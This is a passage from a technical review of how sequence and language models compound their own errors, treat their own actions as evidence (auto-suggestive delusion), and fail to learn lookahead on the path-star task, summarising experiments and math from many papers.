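If limited capacity causes the growth, larger models should suffer less from it. Arora and colleagues made an early measurement on a small model, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Their metric, excess accumulated error, is the percentage by which $E_{\text{gen}}$ exceeds $E_{\text{train}}$. It was 61 percent when the model always chose the most likely next token and 39 percent when it sampled from its predictions. Perplexity, the standard test score for language models, tracked the error per step almost perfectly but predicted the accumulated error poorly, because it uses true prefixes. The source $o$ in this experiment was another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, whose predictions after strange prefixes may themselves be unreliable. A 2019 study by He and others, which Arora and colleagues acknowledge, also found that language models can recover from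 bad prefixes on their own.

Sinha and colleagues needed no stand-in because they used a task with exact answers. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The prompt contains all the knowledge the task needs and each turn provides the next step of the plan, so the model only has to execute it. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

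All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15. Larger models lasted longer. The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was correct. This contradicts the compounding formula's assumption of a constant error rate.

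To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Because the researchers chose the errors, the result can't be due to some runs being harder than others.

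Increasing model size removed the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the proportion of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the text contains, so they follow a history full of errors with more errors. If so, the problem comes partly from training models to predict text, and more capacity will not remove it.

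The Qwen3 thinking models, however, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out reasoning before they answer, were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models favor correct answers over likely continuations, or that the models may just ignore the history, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The second explanation has some independent support, because deleting the history also reduced self-conditioning in models that do not think. Asking those models to check their answers did not fully eliminate it.

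*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) edited the earlier part of models' own long answers and found that errors there lowered later accuracy, separately from the effect of length. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a 400-step bookkeeping task that included a running count of records. The model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one of its past counts, the model continued from the false number in all 20 trials and never corrected it. A reminder of the true count before each message restored the correct count within two steps. A mistake can therefore persist even when the model performs each new step correctly, and a test that counts only new errors would miss it.

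In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether thinking protects a model from more elaborate mistakes. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem and asked the models to check these before writing their own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models on 13 fairly hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
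|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |

The strongest models lost little, but Qwen3-32B lost more than 20 points, even though its family had seemed unaffected in the running-sum task. A likely reason is that the running-sum histories contained only wrong totals, which a model can easily ignore, while a wrong draft contains a whole line of reasoning. In a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the models' new attempts stayed structurally close to the failed one. Telling the models explicitly that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

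*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by 38 percent in mathematics and 40 percent in coding when the conversation contained wrong answers. The researchers also trained small models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, but this did not make them robust to errors in the conversation. When the researchers planted errors in the training conversations, the models scored 43 to 60 percent higher on conversations with errors than models given ordinary reinforcement learning. At least at this size, rewarding correct answers was not enough, and the models also had to encounter mistakes during training, which is the principle behind DAgger.

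### Execution, planning and recovery

In the running-sum task, a model fails even though it is told what to do next at every turn, so this sort of exposure bias is a failure of execution. *LEAD* (2026) likewise attributes many failures on long puzzles to execution errors, and finds that isolating individual steps makes models more reliable. Training a model to correct such errors doesn't necessarily teach it to plan. For example, DAgger can train a network to steer a car left when it is too far right and right when it is too far left, and the network can follow that rule without representing anything that lies ahead.

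Planning can also be present while control fails for reasons unrelated to exposure bias. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, study networks that predict how a compact summary of a scene will change after an action. A separate, hand-written planner samples 300 possible action sequences, uses the network to predict where each would lead, refines the best ones and carries out the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Let $\hat D(u)$ be the predicted cost of a plan $u$, $D(u)$ its true cost, and $g$ the largest difference between the two over all the plans considered. If the planner picks $\hat u$ and the best plan is $u^*$, then

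$$D(\hat u)\;\le\;\hat D(\hat u)+g\;\le\;\hat D(u^*)+g\;\le\;D(u^*)+2g$$

The middle step holds because the planner chose the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Control performance therefore depends on $g$, which depends on predictions about actions that may never have been recorded. The planner tends to choose plans whose predicted cost is low because the network is wrong about them. Training the network on its own multi-step predictions reduces exposure bias along recorded paths, but You and colleagues argue that it does not correct these errors and so does not improve control.

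Their experiments support the argument only in part. Across all the training runs, prediction error on recorded data had almost no rank correlation with success (0.024), while accuracy on states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62. But on an object-pushing task, networks trained on their own multi-step predictions succeeded in 91.3 percent of attempts on average, against 84.7 percent for networks trained one step at a time. The two kinds of network did equally well on a navigation task. There were only three runs of each kind, and one weak run accounts for part of the difference, so it is unclear whether exposure bias affected control here. The planner was the same in every run, so any improvement from multi-step training was in the predictions, not in the ability to plan.

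Recovery is a harder case because a fixed rule cannot correct every mistake. A driver who has drifted half a meter only needs to turn the wheel slightly, but one who has missed an exit needs a new route and must work out several later turns before choosing the next one. Training a model to recover from missed exits would therefore reward planning, provided the exits and road networks vary too much for the model to memorize a response to each. This is the diversity argument again, with the model's own mistakes as a source of new cases.

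There is little evidence that language models recover in this way. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from errors in their reasoning two to three times as often as ordinary chat models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on one test of logical reading. A recovery rate does not show how a model recovered. A model that can always return to the original question can often recover by starting again, without needing to plan a way back from where its mistake left it. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned models to discard a draft after judging it wrong and solve the problem afresh, which restored part of the lost accuracy.

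## When a model takes its own action as evidence

A sequence model has an auto-suggestive delusion when it treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from driving. Drivers slow down when they have heard a forecast of ice, even where they can't see any. A network that trains on recordings of these drivers, but never receives the forecast, can learn that fast driving goes with ice-free roads. If it then controls a car and happens to start fast, it can take its own speed as a sign that there is no ice.

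What the network learned is true of the recordings, because the forecast influenced how fast people drove, but not of the network's own speed, which the forecast never influenced. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this error can arise when a model learns to act by predicting the actions of someone who had information the model lacks.

### One prize and one frog

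In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize and $a$ the number of the box that the player opens. When the model sees the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

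$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\cdot\frac12}{1\cdot\frac12+0\cdot\frac12}=1$$

The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right, since the expert never opens the wrong box.

Suppose the model now chooses the box. Nothing in its input indicates where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of one half and picks one at random. Its choice becomes part of the sequence. Applying the same formula, the model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, but half the time the box contains a frog.

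The location of the prize is a latent confounder, a fact missing from the data that influences both the action and what follows it. It therefore matters whether someone observed the action or chose it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a farmer's lawn sprinkler. A farmer who finds the sprinkler running can infer something about the season, because the season affects how long it runs. If the farmer switches it on, the pavement gets just as slippery, but the farmer learns nothing about the season. Statisticians call the first case conditioning and the second intervening. They write an intervention with the do-operator, as $do(a)$, to mean that something outside the system set $a$. Intervening removes the influence of $a$'s usual causes on $a$ but keeps the influence of $a$ on what comes later.

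If the model treats its choice of box as an intervention, the choice leaves the probability of each arrangement at one half, and the prediction becomes

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_{\theta}P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=1\cdot\tfrac12+0\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

This calculation requires knowing what causes what. Suppose the player chose first, and an assistant then put the prize in the chosen box. Choosing box 1 would then determine where the prize is, so certainty would be justified. The records of boxes and contents would look the same as before, so the model could not infer from them which calculation to use.

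The delusion would also mislead a planner that relied on the model's predictions. Suppose the prize is worth 10 euros, and the player can pay 1 euro to look inside a box first. Looking raises the expected net gain from 5 euros to 9. But a planner that conditions on its own choice would calculate an expected gain of 10 euros from opening either box immediately, so it would not pay to look and would have no reason to prefer one box to the other.

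### Five arms and a failed pull

Ortega and colleagues also study a repeated game in which the expert sometimes errs. The game is a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60 percent of the time, and pulls each of the others 10 percent of the time. The model's input includes every pull and its result, but not which arm is best.

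Suppose the model starts by giving each arm a 0.20 probability of being best, then pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. Bayes' rule multiplies the numbers in each column below. Conditioning on the pull uses all three rows, while treating it as an intervention leaves out the second, because the model's pull did not depend on which arm is best.

| | If arm 3 is best | If a particular other arm is best |
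|---|---|---|
| Probability before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the expert would pull arm 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Chance that arm 3 pays nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Product when conditioning | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Product when intervening | 0.050 | 0.150 |

There are four other arms, so the new probability that arm 3 is best is

$$\frac{0.030}{0.030+4(0.015)}\approx0.33\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{0.050}{0.050+4(0.150)}\approx0.08$$

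by conditioning and by intervening respectively. A conditioning model thus becomes more confident in arm 3 after losing on it. The pull counts six to one in favor of arm 3 over any particular rival, and the loss counts only three to one against, so the odds double. After five straight losses on arm 3, conditioning would give it a probability of 0.89 and intervening about 0.001.

A model that copies the expert's predicted action would pull arm 3 again with a probability of 0.27 if it conditions on its own action and 0.14 if it treats that action as an intervention. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each method, with the best arm labeled 1. In one conditioning run, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. In another it settled on arm 2, and in the third it found arm 1. In all three intervening runs, it tried several arms and pulled mostly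 arm 1 by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but the higher probability of repeating a pull explains why a conditioning model can get stuck on a worse arm.

Treating its own actions as interventions corrects the model's inference but doesn't give it a plan for finding the best arm. The model in effect picks a hypothesis about which arm is best at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. This is called Thompson sampling. The model tries different arms because it is still uncertain, not because of what a pull would reveal. Vuorio and colleagues note that such a policy does not necessarily identify the hidden fact as fast as possible.

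### Why a perfect predictor can still fail

In the slot machine game, even a perfect predictor would repeat losing pulls, because its predictions are right only if the expert made the earlier pulls. This delusion does not come from unfamiliar prefixes. The expert pulls every arm at least 10 percent of the time, so any sequence of pulls and results that the model could produce might also occur in the expert's records. A perfect predictor would give the right probabilities for all of these sequences, so its exposure bias would be zero.

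Vuorio and colleagues confirmed this with a trained network. They generated new expert games for every training update, so the network could not run out of data. Its predictions on the expert's games closely matched those of ideal conditioning. When it played the games itself, it still matched ideal conditioning and did much worse than the expert.

Giving a network more context can lower its performance. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues trained networks to make a simulated animal run at a target speed. The expert knew the target, but the learner received only a signal for whether it was running too fast or too slow. With behavior cloning, giving the learner the last five steps as context lowered performance, though recent steps should in principle help it work out the target. The same addition caused no sharp decline with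 DAgger. Swamy and colleagues call the typical failure latching, which means repeating the previous action, and cite earlier reports of it in steering, braking and acceleration.

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behavior cloning doesn't apply here, because a learner that cannot see what the expert sees cannot adopt the expert's policy.

### Teaching a model to discount its own choices

A model can learn the intervening calculation if its training data include its own actions. Ortega and colleagues propose two training signals, one for observations and one for actions. In factual teaching, the model predicts what the environment will do next, and its loss depends on what actually happens. In counterfactual teaching, the model predicts the expert's next action and then draws an action of its own from that prediction. The expert reveals what it would have done in the same position, and the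 loss is

$$\ell=-\log P(\bar a_t\mid a_{<t},o_{<t})$$

where $\bar a_t$ is the expert's action and $a_{<t}$ and $o_{<t}$ are the model's earlier actions and the observations that followed. Training then discards the expert's action, and the game continues from the model's own.

Suppose the model opens thousands of training games by pulling arm 3. It has no information about which arm is best when it pulls, so arm 3 is best in only a fifth of the games. Among the games in which the pull gave no reward, the share falls to 8 percent. The expert's answers in those games reflect this, so a model that predicts them well learns the intervening probabilities without having to represent the do-operator explicitly.

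The procedure resembles DAgger, although DAgger was designed to cover states missing from the expert's recordings. Ortega and colleagues point out that if there is no hidden fact, DAgger helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. The learner needs the expert's answers when there is a hidden fact, however accurate its predictions are. Vuorio and colleagues found that DAgger solved the problem in three simulated control tasks where the expert had extra information.

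Recordings alone generally can't supply these answers. Suppose a recorded game begins with the expert pulling arm 2, but the learner draws arm 3. The recording doesn't contain the result of pulling arm 3 in that game or the expert's next move after it. Switching to a recording that begins with arm 3 doesn't help. The expert tends to pull the best arm, so arm 3 is best in 60 percent of those recordings, compared with 20 percent of the games in which the learner pulls it. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of pulls and results would have this bias.

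There is an exception under strong assumptions, which few real recordings come close to meeting. Vuorio and colleagues prove that fixed recordings are enough if the hidden fact stays the same throughout each recording, every recording is infinitely long, and the expert tries every action in every situation infinitely often. For example, an endless recording of one slot machine would show how often each arm pays, so a method could identify the best arm without relying on the expert's preferences.

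In Vuorio and colleagues' practical method, a network first acts in the environment without the expert and learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds. Because its own actions do not depend on that fact, it learns not to treat them as evidence of it. They then use the inferred facts to interpret recordings of the expert, and train a policy to copy the expert given each fact. The method matched DAgger on two of the three control tasks and came close on the third.

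Some hidden facts never become clear enough for a model to imitate the expert exactly. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers such cases, where the goal is only to make the gap between the model and the expert as small as possible. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends the problem to hidden facts that change during a task and that the expert only partly knows.

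### A padlock with five unknown switches

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on its own attempts can reduce the delusion without an expert's help. In their game, a padlock with 15 two-way switches opens when every switch matches a secret code. The player flips one switch per turn. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five change at random.

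The expert knows the whole code and needs at most 15 flips. A small transformer trained on the expert's games can learn the ten fixed digits, but it cannot work out the last five from its input. It also learns that when the expert flips one of the last five switches, the switch ends up in the right position, which is not true of the model's own guesses. A player who does not know the last five digits may have to try many of the 32 possible combinations.

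After this training, Douglas and colleagues recorded the model's own attempts, marked the unsuccessful ones as failures and trained the model further on them. They measured the delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability that the lock would open next and the true probability. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and 1.386 when the model is certain of success but the true chance is one in four.

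| Training | Delusion measure | Accuracy in finding the code |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own attempts | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | Not given | 0.05% |

The further training made the model's predictions about the lock much more realistic, but the model opened the lock barely more often. According to an appendix to the paper, a model trained on its own failures can choose better strategies, such as trying more combinations. If that happened here, it had little effect on accuracy. The experiment shows that feedback can correct a model's predictions about its own actions while barely improving its choice of actions.

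The box example shows why the correction works. If the model opens boxes at random and someone records the contents, half the records for box 1 end with a frog. Ordinary prediction on these records gives a probability of one half, which is also the probability under an intervention. Douglas and colleagues prove the general version, assuming that the environment draws the hidden fact independently of the model's action and returns the true result.

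Neither the proof nor the experiment shows that the attempts have to be the model's own. The expert's games contained no failures, so almost any games with failures might have made the model less confident. In theory, records from another player who lacked the code would be equally useful. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on random play, but only from scratch, so the experiment does not show whether the model needed to learn from its own actions or just to see more failures. They also designed the game to produce a delusion, so it does not indicate how common delusions are elsewhere.

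### When the hidden fact comes to light

If the boxes were made of glass, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer, because the choice of box would add no information to what the model already saw. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be negligible in many real tasks. For example, a camera image of a snow-covered road may reveal as much about the risk of ice as the driver's forecast did.

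In less clear cases, the result depends on how much evidence the expert's actions and the environment's responses each give about the hidden fact. Suppose the slot machine expert pulled the best arm only 30 percent of the time and each other arm 17.5 percent. A pull of arm 3 would then multiply the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 1.7, but a loss would still divide them by three. One failed pull would therefore lower the probability of arm 3 even if the model conditioned on its own action. Vuorio and colleagues likewise expect the largest delusions where experts act predictably and the environment's responses are noisy.

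Swamy and colleagues mapped this dependence by varying how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. For each setting, they ran 100 trials with five arms and checked whether the learner still made more mistakes than the expert after 2,000 pulls. The boundary between settings where behavior cloning succeeded and settings where it failed was sharp, so a cloned policy that works well in one environment may fail in another that is only slightly noisier. In one failing setting, the cloned policy kept repeating an arm it had picked at random and did no better than chance. Training on the learner's own actions matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information.

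### Whether the delusion explains hallucination

Language models learn from text whose writers often knew things they did not state. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author have usually looked the name up, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and add details that fit.

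Ortega and colleagues write out the correction for a short exchange. A user writes a word $u_1$, the model adds a word $m$, and the user writes another word, $u_2$. If $\theta$ stands for what the user knows, the model should update by

$$P(\theta\mid u_1,do(m),u_2)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(u_1\mid\theta)\,P(u_2\mid\theta,u_1,m)$$

Ordinary conditioning would also multiply by $P(m\mid\theta,u_1)$, as though the user had written the model's word too. The right prediction therefore depends on who wrote each word, even when the text is identical. Chat models receive markers that separate the user's words from their own, so they could in principle learn to treat the two differently, but only from training data where authorship affects the right prediction.

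Training the model on its own text would not be enough. In the padlock game, the environment supplied the true result of every attempt, but text the model writes alone includes no such correction. If the model wrongly writes that Maxwell is the author and then writes a biography to match, training on that text teaches it to repeat the error. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding unmarked model output to a web corpus would have this effect.

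Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models for future work. Two experiments from 2025 come close to such tests. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". When the second question came with no new information or advice, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated if its first answer was hidden. If the answer was visible, its confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it never changed its answer.

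A model would do this if it treated its own guess as evidence. The effect also weakened when the model could easily check the answer. When Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one, the model changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time.

When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size, showing it no longer made the model less likely to switch. This result is harder to explain, because another model's answer is real evidence and a sensible reader should give it more weight than a repetition of their own guess. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive for self-consistency. A narrower version of the delusion could also fit the result, if training had taught the model that only text in its own role comes from an informed writer.

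The measure of confidence comes from the probabilities of the possible answers, so it can't show why a model gives a high probability to repeating "b". The model might take its first answer as evidence about the city, or it might only be reflecting the fact that people rarely change their answer a moment later.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested 14 open models without special reasoning training by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. A model whose accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent would have a blind spot of 75 percent. The average blind spot was 64.5 percent. Tsui proposes the blind spot as an explanation of why models build on their own hallucinations.

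The test shows that models treat text differently depending on whose turn it appears in, but not that they draw false conclusions from it. Some of the errors were as simple as "one plus one is three", where there is no hidden fact to infer. Tsui traces the blind spot to fine-tuning data in which writers almost never correct themselves. A model that imitates such data could leave an error uncorrected without becoming more confident that the statement is true. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, but this fits both explanations. In human writing, "Wait" often introduces a correction, so for a predictor it is evidence that the preceding statement was wrong.

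Errors that models made on their own give a lower estimate of the blind spot. When Tsui presented errors that models had left uncorrected as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its output in a new session, where the text would count as outside input, but does not measure whether this removes the blind spot.

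The Maxwell example suggests a more direct test. After a model guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper, a researcher could ask which university the paper came from. If the model treats its guess as evidence, it should favor Maxwell's university, and it should do so less often after learning that the name came from a random draw. A habit of repeating earlier answers could not by itself produce this effect, because the second question requires a new answer.

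## Tasks where next-token training fails to teach lookahead

A model can perform badly even without exposure bias, because teacher forcing can fail to produce a good predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for this failure in lookahead tasks, where a model can choose an early token correctly only by first working out a later one. They designed the path-star task to be about the simplest such task.

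### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a central start node and several arms leading out from it. Each arm is a chain of nodes, and the arms share only the start node. The model receives the graph's edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal, which is the last node of one arm. It must write out the path from start to goal.

Suppose node 7 is the start, one arm runs 7→3→9→4, and the other runs 7→12→5→8. With node 8 as the goal, the input is

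$$5\to8,\quad 7\to3,\quad 9\to4,\quad 12\to5,\quad 3\to9,\quad 7\to12;\qquad \text{start }7,\ \text{goal }8$$

and the right answer is 7, 12, 5, 8. The usual notation for a graph with $d$ arms and $l$ nodes on each path, counting the start, is $G(d,l)$, so this one is $G(2,4)$. The labels are random and change from graph to graph, so remembering old routes is no help.

The only difficult node is the one after 7, which could be 3 or 12. A solver can choose between them by working backward from the goal: 5 leads to 8, 12 leads to 5, and 7 leads to 12. A model that answers directly must do all of this in its activations before it writes 12.

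### From a revealed answer to an unlearnable first node

Under teacher forcing, the model's input already contains the 12 when it predicts the next node, and only one edge in the list begins with that number. The model can look up that edge and copy the 5, then find the 8 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The lookup gives the right node on every graph, so training on more data does not steer the model away from it.

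The lookup fails only for 12, the node after 7, because two edges begin with 7. Learning to predict the other nodes from the goal could have prepared the model to predict 12, since 5 is one step back from the goal and 12 is two. But once the model predicts 5 and 8 perfectly by lookup, those predictions produce almost no gradient, so the model has to learn the whole backward calculation from its errors on 12 alone.

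Those errors barely raise the average loss. A model that guesses between two arms and looks up everything else has a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ on the first node after the start and close to zero elsewhere. On $G(2,20)$, its loss averages about 0.035 per token, even though half of its answers are wrong.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also give an argument for why one node is such a poor teacher. Suppose the right calculation is a chain of $l$ operations, each chosen from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of candidates. A candidate might be "find this node in the edge list and copy the token $k$ places before it", where only one value of $k$ gives the node's predecessor. A single wrong operation leads to an unrelated node, so a chain with one mistake scores no better than a chain with nothing right. The learner gets no sign that it is close, and can only try combinations. The time this takes grows at least in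 proportion to

$$|\mathcal{C}|^{\,l}$$

With 10 candidate operations for each step, there are 10,000 chains of four operations and a billion chains of nine. If the learner got separate feedback on each operation, it would need at most 90 trials for a chain of nine.

Bachmann and Nagarajan list several exceptions to the proposition. The search is manageable if the path is short, or if earlier training has taught the network to trace paths. Tracing a path repeats one operation, so a network biased toward using the same operation at every step would have only $|\mathcal{C}|$ possibilities to try. A network might also learn a method that handles several steps in parallel, or memorize the task if there are few possible graphs. The proposition therefore explains how the task could be very hard to learn, but it does not prove that a teacher-forced transformer must fail.

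### What the networks learned

For each size of graph, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training examples with labels drawn from 100 numbers. The test graphs had the same shape and differed only in their labels and the order of their edges, so a failure could not be due to unfamiliar sizes. They trained GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer starting from random parameters; GPT-2 large, a 36-layer model pretrained on ordinary text; and Mamba, a recurrent network that carries a summary of its input forward instead of using attention.

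The table gives the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 large, with two alternative ways of training it.

| Graph | Guessing an arm | Teacher forcing | Reversed path | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G(2,5)$ | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| $G(2,20)$ | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| $G(5,5)$ | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| $G(10,5)$ | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| $G(20,5)$ | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

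With ordinary teacher forcing, GPT-2 large did no better than picking an arm at random. GPT-Mini and Mamba were also close to chance on the first four graphs, and got no answers right on $G(20,5)$, where all the networks had trouble fitting the training data.

Bachmann and Nagarajan checked for the cheat by giving the networks a randomly chosen neighbor of the start as the first step. In the example above, this would sometimes mean giving the model 3 when the goal is 8. On the four smaller graphs, the networks followed the given arm to its end 95.9 to 100 percent of the time. GPT-Mini almost always completed the path when it received the correct first node, even on arms of 40 nodes, so compounding errors contributed little to the failure.

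They also trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first node after the start, with no later nodes to look up, and it still performed at chance. So the cheat does not make this node harder to predict than when it is the only target, but it removes the help the rest of the path could have given.

Reversing the path makes every prediction a lookup. The model writes 8, then finds the only edge that ends in 8 and writes 5, and so on back to 7. GPT-2 large solved every graph this way, which shows that it could learn each backward step. But the reversed task no longer requires lookahead, because the model can find each node from the one it has just written.

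Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the true answer in the input with blanks. The model maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{teacherless}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(p,r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P_\theta\left(r_i\mid p,\,b_{<i}\right)\right]$$

where $b_{<i}$ stands for blanks in place of the true tokens before position $i$. It must then produce every node from the graph and the goal alone. Where this worked, the network had to hold the entire path in its activations before writing the first node, which is latent planning. On $G(5,5)$ it learned the nodes near the goal first, as one would expect if it was learning to work backward.

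The success was limited, however, as GPT-2 large failed on the two hardest graphs, GPT-Mini learned only $G(2,5)$, and Mamba learned none. In most of these failures, the networks could not even fit the training data, probably because no easy shortcut remained. Still, the successful runs used the same recorded paths as teacher forcing, and the model's outputs did not affect its inputs. In those cases, teacher forcing had failed because it revealed the answer during training, not because the model learned from recordings.

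### Whether the cheat is the real obstacle

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes part of this explanation. "Supervision adulteration" means giving a model extra information that spoils the training signal for the intended task, as the revealed path does. Frydenlund argues that removing the path is unnecessary if the training data also contain easier versions of the problem.

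Frydenlund trained small transformers on 100 million newly generated graphs per run, so the models could not memorize a fixed set. With ordinary teacher forcing, they did no better than chance, even on graphs of nine nodes. Several small changes made the task learnable, at least on small graphs. One was to hide some of the earlier answer nodes or replace them with random ones. Another was to train on graphs whose arms branched in a particular way and then test on ordinary path-star graphs.

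The most informative change was to let any node on the correct arm be the goal, instead of always the last one. In the example, the model would still have to write 7, 12, 5, 8, but the goal might be 5 or even 12. If the goal is 12, the model only has to copy it. If it is 5, the model has to go back one edge, and if it is 8, two. Learning each case prepares the network for the next, so it no longer has to learn the entire calculation at once. Mixing graphs with different path lengths also helped. With both changes, the true path remained in the input and the Clever Hans cheat was still available, so the cheat alone cannot explain the failure.

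None of these methods worked reliably as the arms grew longer or more numerous, and their success also depended on the details of training. When Frydenlund varied the goal under conditions close to the original ones, including a fixed dataset, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. Frydenlund also discusses a 2025 study by Saparov and others, which found that transformers could learn to search more varied graphs but had more trouble as the graphs grew.

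Part of the difficulty comes from the transformer's usual design, in which each position can read only earlier positions. The network therefore needs different ways of connecting the edges 12→5 and 5→8, depending on which is listed first. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges in order, though still mixed with those of other arms, transformers could learn small graphs with ordinary teacher forcing.

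Frydenlund doubts that the path-star task tests planning at all. In one experiment, the models had to list the first and last node of every arm before giving the path. They learned to find the nodes next to the start and sort them, but usually could not identify the last node of the corresponding arm. Only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Following a given arm to its end involves no choice, so the models seem to struggle with tracing a chain of edges internally.

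This is a good argument against treating path-star as a test of learned search. It is less convincing as an argument about planning, which does not require comparing alternatives. A network that cannot trace an arm internally cannot plan in this task, but the same weakness would hurt it in tasks unrelated to planning, such as identifying someone's great-grandmother from a shuffled list of parents and children.

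### Training a predictor to look further ahead

Most later remedies make the model predict something beyond the next token. In multi-token prediction, extra output layers predict tokens several places ahead from the same activations. At node 7 in the example, one of these layers has to predict 5 before 12 appears in the input, so looking up a single edge is not enough.

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) argue in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* that predicting the exact token at each distance is too hard. In their alternative, token-order prediction, a second output layer ranks tokens by how soon they will next appear. At node 7, it should rank 12 first, then 5, then 8, with nodes from the other arm below these. They trained 8-layer transformers on 300,000 graphs of each size, with 30 possible labels. The table shows the percentage of correct paths.

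| Training | $G(3,3)$ | $G(3,5)$ | $G(5,3)$ | $G(5,5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Next two tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Next four tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Next token and token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Next-token training failed even on $G(3,3)$, where only one node lies between the start and the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan had expected paths this short to be easy to learn. On $G(5,5)$, a model trained to predict four tokens ahead did no better than chance, even though four tokens covered the whole path from the start. Predicting more tokens is therefore not always enough, and the form of the extra target also matters.

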